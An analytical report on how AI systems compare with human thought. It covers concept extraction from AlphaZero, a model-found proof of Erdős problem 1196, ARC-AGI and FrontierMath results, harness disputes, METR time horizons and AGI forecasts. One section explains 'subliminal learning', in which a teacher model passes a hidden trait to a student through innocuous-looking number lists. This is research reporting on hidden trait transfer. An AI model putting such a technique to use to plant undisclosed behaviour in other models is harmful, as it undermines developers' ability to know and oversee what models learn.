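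DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess ideas from its network and tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

The researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected. As with a probe, they looked for a weighted sum of the network's activity that was higher for the preferred lines. Each sum was a candidate concept without a name or description. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and it contained information missing from human games.

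For each remaining concept, the researchers chose positions that illustrated it well and used them as puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried some puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had only about a dozen puzzles in each round, so the smallest gain came from one extra correct answer. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, call the human study preliminary.

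The study had no comparison group, so practice with this kind of puzzle could explain some of the improvement. The researchers also kept only the concepts that another program could learn, which may have excluded the ones people would find hardest. The study suggests that the best players can learn some of the concepts that AlphaZero uses and they do not, but it cannot show how many.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a chess program that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which drive the program's grandmaster-level play. They describe these layers as drifting towards "alien representations".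 The lower accuracy shows that human concepts are harder to find there, but it does not show what the network uses instead or whether a grandmaster could learn it.

### Imitation and trial and error

AlphaZero could play differently from humans because it learned from winning and losing. Suppose 9,999 players out of 10,000 choose move A in some position, which wins half the time, and one chooses move B, which wins 60 per cent of the time. A network trained to imitate these players gets the lowest penalty by giving B a probability of 0.0001. Training it on more of their games will not raise that probability, even though B wins more often.

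A network trained by trial and error changes its preference for a move, on average, in proportion to

probability of trying the move × (win rate of the move − average win rate)

B wins more often than average, so the network becomes more likely to play it and eventually plays little else. This can be slow because the network tries B only once in 10,000 games at the start, and it would not discover a move it never tried. AlphaZero reduced this problem by starting without human habits and searching ahead from each position.

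In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton extend this argument to AI in general. They think that human data is nearly exhausted as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that future agents will learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through trial and error. A system that imitates human reasoning also inherits the errors of the period that reasoning comes from. Silver and Sutton suggest that one trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits.

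The argument is strongest where a program can check the result, as with games and formal proofs. In other fields, developers still depend on people, either to write text for models to imitate or to judge which outputs to reward.

A system can also become better than the people it imitates. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and it reached a rating of about 1,500 when it stuck closely to its most probable moves. Players blunder in different ways, so the most popular move is often better than a typical player's choice. This doesn't work when almost everyone makes the same mistake, as they do with moves A and B.

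### A sixty-year-old problem about whole numbers

Language models now produce results that warrant the same tests. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. The problem is number 1196 in an online catalogue of problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

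The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, and so do all the primes, but 3 and 12 cannot belong to the same one. Mathematicians measure the size of a primitive set A by adding up a small amount for each member:

f(A) = sum of 1 / (a log a) over every a in A

Erdős proved in 1935 that this sum never exceeds a fixed limit. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the limit approaches 1 for primitive sets restricted to larger and larger numbers. The lowest limit anyone had proved for such sets was about 1.399, a result by Jared Lichtman.

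*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture. Its eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. The first author, Boris Alexeev, lists OpenAI as his affiliation.

The proof uses a random walk through the whole numbers. At each step, the walk divides the current number n by a prime or a power of a prime, q, with probability

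Λ(q) / log n

where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p. From 12, the walk divides by 2 with probability 0.28, by 4 with probability 0.28 and by 3 with probability 0.44. These add up to 1 because 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The same holds for every number.

In one version of the argument, the walk runs in reverse. It starts at 1 and moves upwards, and every number it visits is a multiple of all the earlier ones. The walk can visit a primitive set at most once, so the probabilities of visiting the set's members add up to at most 1. For a large number a, the probability of a visit is very close to 1 / (a log a). The sum f(A) can therefore be only slightly more than 1 when every member of A is large, as the conjecture states.

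GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof in what Alexeev and colleagues call an autonomous run, and a similar run settled another conjecture from 1966. People contributed more to some of the other results. One is a short new proof of Lichtman's theorem that the primes have the largest sum of any primitive set. The human authors supplied its downward walk and suggested two of its supporting results. They also wrote and reviewed all the final proofs, sometimes starting from the model's versions. Math Inc. has translated a version of the proof of problem 1196 into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

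The model passes the result test on this problem, since specialists had studied primitive sets for decades without reaching the conjectured limit. What this implies about models' general mathematical ability is less clear. Nautilus says language models have solved many decades-old problems like this one in recent months, but a list of successes means little without the number of failed attempts. Nobody knows how many mathematicians seriously tried this problem either.

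The method test gives a mixed result. Alexeev and colleagues call the method new and say that earlier researchers seem to have overlooked it since Erdős's 1935 paper. But its parts are familiar. Number theorists routinely use the function Λ, and Alexeev and colleagues say one can view their arguments as generalising a short proof that David Lubell published in 1966. They add that much earlier work on primitive sets implicitly used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor. That walk suits a broader class of sets, for which the sum can exceed the conjectured limit by a factor of about 1.78, which in retrospect helps to explain why a different walk was needed. The model combined known ideas in a new way, as people do in many good papers.

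The learning test has the clearest answer, because mathematicians understood the method, simplified it and used it to prove other results. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky noticed that similar results hold for polynomials and for permutations, and Sawin and Kevin Barreto independently found an exact formula for the weights behind the upward walk. In this respect, the proof is much more like move 37 than a chess endgame table. But it reveals little about how the model searched, because a proof contains only the argument that worked.

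### A trait hidden in numbers

Language models can also learn from data in which a person would find nothing to learn. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a second model, the student, on these lists, which never mention cats. The student sometimes replies "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

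Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and in a small open-weight model. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different base models. This suggests that the numbers do not contain a code that a clever enough reader could learn. Cloud and colleagues argue that when two models start from the same weights, the changes that make the student produce the teacher's numbers also push it towards the teacher's other behaviour.

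This is good evidence that models are alien in the weak sense, because no person could acquire a love of cats from such a list. It does not meet the result test for superhuman achievement, because the student solves no problem by acquiring the trait.

The effect may also be limited to one way of training models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, the technique Centaur's developers used, which trains only a small set of added weights. The researchers concentrated on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so it is less certain that the explanation covers the GPT results.

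### Legg and Hutter's formula

The three tests still compare a system with people. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does not:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program. Each environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.

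K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives more weight to simple environments. One that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores highly by doing well across many environments, especially simple ones, whether or not it thinks like a person.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. More seriously, a program's length depends on the computer or programming language it is written for. Hutter, who helped invent the measure, concludes with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this makes it "entirely subjective".

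If translating programs from one language to another takes 20 extra bits, changing the language can multiply an environment's weight by up to 2^20, or about a million. Someone who wanted a chess program to score as more intelligent than a person could choose a language in which chess has a very short description. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring the language to be easy to translate into some standard one, but objects that someone would still have to choose the standard. If people chose the language that seemed most natural to them, the measure would depend on human preferences after all.

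The formula also gives no special weight to the world people live in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares Google's self-driving car with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, which would start out knowing nothing about Earth. AIXI would drive worse at first but do better in environments that have nothing to do with driving. Language models, by contrast, start with an enormous amount of knowledge about this world, so a low score on a universal measure would be weak evidence about how capable they are here.

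### Zenil's test

*SuperARC*, a 2026 paper from Hector Zenil's group by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, turns a related idea into a practical test. It treats intelligence, or at least the part that science needs, as the ability to find a short rule that reproduces some data and predicts what comes next. In the main test, the researchers gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that generates each one.

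For the sequence 0101010101, a model could answer "repeat 01 five times". It could also list the positions of the ones, or simply copy the sequence. All three answers are correct, but only the first expresses a rule. The scoring formula reflects this:

score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂ / 10 + δ₃ρ₃ / 100

Here ρ₃ is the share of sequences that the model copied, ρ₂ is the share for which it listed positions, and ρ₁ is the share for which it gave another kind of correct formula. Each δ measures, from 0 to 1, how much answers of that type compressed the sequence. A perfect system would score 1, and a system that only copied could score at most 0.01.

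| System | Other correct formula | Positions listed | Copied | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

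Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have often gotten worse at this kind of reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* says the results show that leading models are still far from general intelligence or superintelligence.

The zeros may be misleading. A program that copied every sequence without understanding any of them would have scored higher than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 can surely copy a short string of digits, so its score probably reflects how it interpreted the request or how the researchers graded its answers. It may have attempted real formulas and got them slightly wrong, which scores lower than not attempting a formula.

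The perfect score belongs to Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method, which combines a stored table of short programs with a way of joining their outputs. They write that it "would achieve" perfect scores by design. They also use it to measure how well the models' answers compress the sequences, so the top-scoring method is part of the scoring. They acknowledge that its estimates depend on how one divides a sequence into blocks, but argue that the models' failures are too large for this to matter.

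The researchers also left whole-number sequences out of the main ranking because models did much better on them and had probably seen many of them in training. This is a reasonable precaution against memorised answers, but the remaining task is very narrow. The paper reports no human scores on it, and the researchers do not necessarily expect people to do well.

If the test measures an ability essential to mathematical creativity, a model family that scores zero should struggle to produce new mathematics. But GPT-5.4 Pro, a close successor of GPT-5.2, found the proof of problem 1196. Zenil told Nautilus that the systems now solving old mathematical problems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic systems, which manipulate exact rules. That may be true of some, but Alexeev and colleagues describe the formal checking of problem 1196 in Lean as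 separate work by other programs, and they do not say that the original run relied on a symbolic system.

### Is a language model only a compression of human thought?

Zenil also describes language models as compressors that squeeze much of humanity's knowledge into a small system. This is almost literally true of the first stage of training. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a program can use that prediction to store the token in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. Some people infer that such a model can only repeat what the people who wrote its training text already knew.

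A good compression can contain more than anyone noticed in the original data, so the inference does not follow. Newton's laws summarise a huge number of observations in a few lines, and in 1846 astronomers used them to work out where to look for Neptune, which nobody had yet recognised as a planet. Likewise, a model that had compressed all of number theory might connect two ideas that no author had put together. The proof of problem 1196 looks like an example. Such a discovery would still be made of human ideas, so the objection still gives some reason to doubt that the method is alien.

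Reinforcement learning provides a stronger reply, because it adds information that was never in the text. When a program checks a model's attempted proof, the model learns something new about mathematics from the result. Each pass or fail result carries at most one bit, but a model can make millions of attempts. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without training on any human games.

Unlike AlphaZero, language models start their trial and error from human text. A method that this text makes very improbable will hardly ever come up, so training can rarely reward it. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given many. Training seemed to have made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. That year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues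 trained a small model for much longer and reported that it could solve some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it is still unclear how far reinforcement learning can take a language model from human methods. A mathematical proof could help answer this. If a model produced a proof that Lean accepted but specialists still could not explain after years of study, and the proof was more than a long list of cases, it would be hard to call the method a compression of human thought.

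## What current systems still do badly, and which gaps last

A model that can prove a 60-year-old conjecture may still miscount a row of identical letters. Some of these weaknesses disappear with the next release, but others have persisted through every generation so far.

A failure may reflect when a test took place, which model took it or how researchers set it up, rather than a limit of language models in general. *Continual-ARC* (2026) cites results in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 solved 16 of 100 visual puzzles at low reasoning effort, 45 at high effort and 55 at maximum effort. Researchers may also forbid tools that anyone would use in practice, such as a line of code for counting letters.

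How long a gap lasts depends mostly on its cause. If a model fails because the software around it deletes its notes, a programmer can probably fix that in a day. If it fails because developers never trained it on similar tasks, new training may help. A gap caused by the architecture should remain after both fixes and appear in every model of the same design, but it lasts only until someone changes the design.

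### Limits that fell

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average. The top score for a language model was 3.0 per cent in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and 95.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November.

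Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose just as fast. The best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. The two scores come from different versions of the set, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and had meanwhile corrected Tier 4 and cut it from 50 problems to 43. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the old Tier 4 unsolvable, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent, so the errors can't explain a score of 5.

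The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is less clear in meaning. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles, although the prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and never mentioned colours. The model had clearly learned the format, but how much this raised its score is unknown, and people also get better at puzzles with practice.

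Both tests are easy to train for because a program can check the answers. A low score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported a sharper failure. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so researchers can make the puzzle harder by adding discs.

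On easy versions of a puzzle, ordinary models did as well as or better than models that reason before they answer. Reasoning helped on versions of medium difficulty, but beyond a certain size both kinds of model scored zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the procedure for solving the puzzle. The Apple group saw this as a sign of fundamental limits in how such models reason.

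Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment that listed Claude Opus as its first author. He objected that the full list of moves was too long for the models to write, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. Lawsen later said the comment had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

The objection that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution is correct, and it removes part of the evidence. The objection that models ran out of room to write their answers is weaker. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi needs 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, and the models could write several times as much. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests later in 2025, models easily solved large river crossings that had solutions but still failed the Tower of Hanoi at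 around eight discs.

A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and never corrects a mistake, will finish the puzzle with probability

0.999^(2ⁿ − 1)

This is 77 per cent for eight discs, 36 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for twelve. Rare errors could explain much of the fall, though not why the models wrote less. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used a separate call to a small model for each move, gave it the rule for choosing the move, and selected among repeated answers by vote. The result shows that a harness can overcome unreliable execution. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the work, because people had divided up the problem in advance. The Apple study also didn't compare the models with people,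 few of whom would write out a thousand moves without an error.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each completed level earns

level score = (actions by a typical successful person / actions by the model)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A low score can therefore mean either that a model was lost or that it was slow.

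ARC Prize's claim that people can solve every game is about people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. The formula likewise bases its typical person only on those who completed the level.

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported one set of results with the Standard harness and another with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

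| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. In November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so these scores may not be comparable with 62.7.

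The dispute over which harness is fair began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6's score by discarding its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new score of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8 per cent. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI claimed a threefold one, so the two scores probably don't come from the same games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted general settings that every customer can use but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark.

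The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, because people remember why they made their last move.

Researchers also disagree about what made the games hard. In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) translated five of them into short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the official test, beat all five in about as many steps as people. This suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty, although translation may remove other difficulties too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to perception. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, using a median of 23 per cent fewer actions than people. But adding a briefing and a map raised its score from 59.4 to 63.5 per cent, a modest gain if perception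 was the main obstacle.

The ARC Prize Foundation denies that perception was the obstacle. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, so it could evidently read the grid. But the harness let the model run code on its past observations, so it may have relied partly on code to read the grid. On another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero with or without the harness.

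Training on similar games is a third possible cause. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits the training explanation.

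DiG-bench avoids the problem of perception because all 70 of its games consist of short strings of characters. Players have to discover the rules, such as one game's rule that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Opus 5 won 50 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when Battleday and colleagues told it the rules, so it struggled almost entirely with discovering them. At least one person beat each game on the first attempt. Many of these players were keen puzzle-solvers, and the study gives no human success rate, so it can't show how a typical person would compare with Opus 5.

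Part of this gap is closing as well. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes its theory of a game as a program. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far, uses it to plan, and abandons a plan at the first wrong prediction. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games without Schema and all 21 with it. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent in its usual coding harness and 99.2 per cent with Schema.

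In a smaller test with Opus 4.8, the score fell from 72.9 to 58.8 per cent when the model wrote its theory in prose, and to 52.4 per cent when it no longer checked its predictions during play. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness. Their scores come from public games, which are easier than the private ones and which anyone designing a harness can study. A harness that helps on one benchmark can also fail to help on another. Prime Agent scored 95.5 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Opus 5, but did no better than the model alone on the hardest DiG-bench games.

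### Reliability on long tasks

METR estimates each model's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate as well as at 50 per cent. Suppose that a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate λ per minute of skilled-human time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = e^(−λt)

This is 0.5 when t = ln 2 / λ, and 0.8 when t = ln 1.25 / λ. The ratio of the second time to the first is 0.223 / 0.693, so the 80 per cent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon for any λ.

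METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, put its 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at 289 minutes. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of task length, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. The model therefore failed 20 per cent of 27-minute tasks, about three times the 6 per cent that a constant rate predicts. It did better than predicted on very long tasks. For a task four times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, METR's fitted curve implies a success rate of about 31 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a constant rate.

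The most likely explanation is that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A model may fail a short task because it lacks a skill the task needs, yet do well on a long one made up of routine work. If so, developers would have to find and train the missing skills as well as reduce the number of slips per minute. They already have agents test their own code and use second models to review it, which helps most when a mistake is easy to detect.

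METR distrusts its longest time horizon estimates because its current suite has few tasks that take people more than 16 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. In May 2026 METR said only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Even for Opus 4.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under two hours to over 20.

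An 80 per cent success rate may also not be below the human level. Skilled people fail some tasks too, and METR bases its length for most tasks on how long people's successful attempts took.

### Learning that lasts

An employee who learns on Monday how a client likes reports written still knows it on Friday, but a language model loses the lesson unless it is still in the context or the software running the model has saved it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories.

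Updating the weights after every conversation is possible, but new training tends to damage what the network already knows, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71 per cent after LoRA, the technique used for Centaur. When they used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 per cent. The forgetting therefore seems to come from both the architecture and the training method, and researchers are changing both.

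Others doubt that the weights need to change, since models learn quickly from information in their context. In *Continual-ARC*, which measures how models acquire skills over a long stream of tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25 of 40 ARC-AGI-3 levels even though the researchers cleared its memory before each one. It solved nearly all of them after watching a solver play another level of the same game. A harness that saved such demonstrations could let the model use them months later.

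Saved notes work best for lessons that people can put into words. The participants who sorted cars for weeks learned a skill they could hardly have written down. Notes also take up part of a model's context each time it rereads them. The lack of lasting learning looks like the most durable gap in this section, because it has persisted through every generation of leading models and better harnesses only work around it.

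### How much data a model needs

A child hears up to about 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

Much of the text used to train language models teaches facts that no child knows, so comparing its size with the amount of language a child hears exaggerates how much more data models need to learn a language. In the BabyLM Challenge, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues started in 2023, entrants train models on at most 100 million words. The best entries did about as well on grammar tests as models trained on far more text, though they went through their text many more times than a child could. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. It learned to match many everyday words to pictures, choosing the right picture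 out of four about 62 per cent of the time.

Children also see, touch and ask questions, and evolution has prepared them to learn. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from architecture and how much from the kind of data. Researchers are testing both with smaller datasets, video and training in simulated worlds.

Lappin concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. He says they do well on inference tests that resemble their training data but lose accuracy quickly on other material. Astra has since learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people did, which counts against a general version of his claim about efficiency. A model can apparently learn very inefficiently during training and efficiently afterwards, much as someone with decades of experience picks up a new card game in minutes.

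### Research judgement

Research also requires deciding which question matters, which result to distrust and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

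Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question may undervalue a different approach to it. Still, the outcome differs from the successes in mathematics, where the run that settled problem 1196 started from a precise conjecture and produced a result that others could check line by line.

The ARC Prize Foundation points to training as the explanation, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on their answers. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth a year's work, so training has little to reward. The foundation overstates the contrast with people when it says that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one in ten gets it right when the rule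 concerns letters and numbers, but most do when it concerns drinking ages.

If models judge poorly because they lack exact feedback, their judgement should improve more slowly than their mathematics or programming. Developers could ask experts to grade proposals, though this would also teach models the experts' blind spots. They could also train models to predict which experiments will succeed.

### LeCun's case

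Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta in 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of system. His best-known argument is about errors. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

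(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand, this is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and close to zero after 10,000.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't fit current models well. Many wrong tokens don't make the final answer wrong, and a model trained to reason can detect a mistake and backtrack. If errors simply accumulated, a longer chain of thought would usually make answers worse, but on hard problems it often makes them better.

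LeCun's second argument is harder to answer. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large model. LeCun infers that text alone can't teach a system how the physical world behaves. He wants to train networks on video to predict what will happen in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, and then use those predictions to plan. The byte count overstates the case, since what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, and children born blind learn to talk and reason. But models still match people poorly on video and physical reasoning, and larger and newer models have only partly improved the match, as LeCun would expect.

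The strongest reply to LeCun is that systems built on language models now do much of what he says they can't. Astra entered games it had never seen, worked out how they behaved and built what ARC Prize calls "compact symbolic world models" to plan with. LeCun could answer that these games, unlike a kitchen, are deterministic, change only when the player acts and have fixed goals. ARC Prize acknowledges these limits.

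The two sides also disagree about what counts as a language model. Leading systems now learn from images and from trial and error, and they run programs and keep notes. LeCun may well be right if his claim concerns only networks trained to predict text, but then the claim no longer applies to these systems. If he means any system with such a network at its core, the games are evidence against him, and a robot that used one to run an unfamiliar household would be much stronger evidence.

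## Forecasts of when models will match or surpass human thought

LeCun thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but many others have predicted when they will. According to the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), experts say superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Nothing that happens in 2027 could prove this wrong, because "may" covers any probability above zero and the headline doesn't define superintelligence.

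Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, finds a similar problem in the *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Benaich grades his predictions a year later and counts one with several conditions as correct only if it meets them all, but this rule doesn't help grade "AGI 2027", which states no conditions.

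### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks some of them when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers without help. It asks others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round researchers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. In 2016, the answers were 45 and 120 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every occupation" makes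 people think of nurses and plumbers, while "every task" makes them think of work on a computer.

Definitions of AGI also vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which presents forecasts from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

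The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers using a less demanding standard: a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought such a system already existed. Researchers therefore disagree about dates partly because they disagree about what current models can do.

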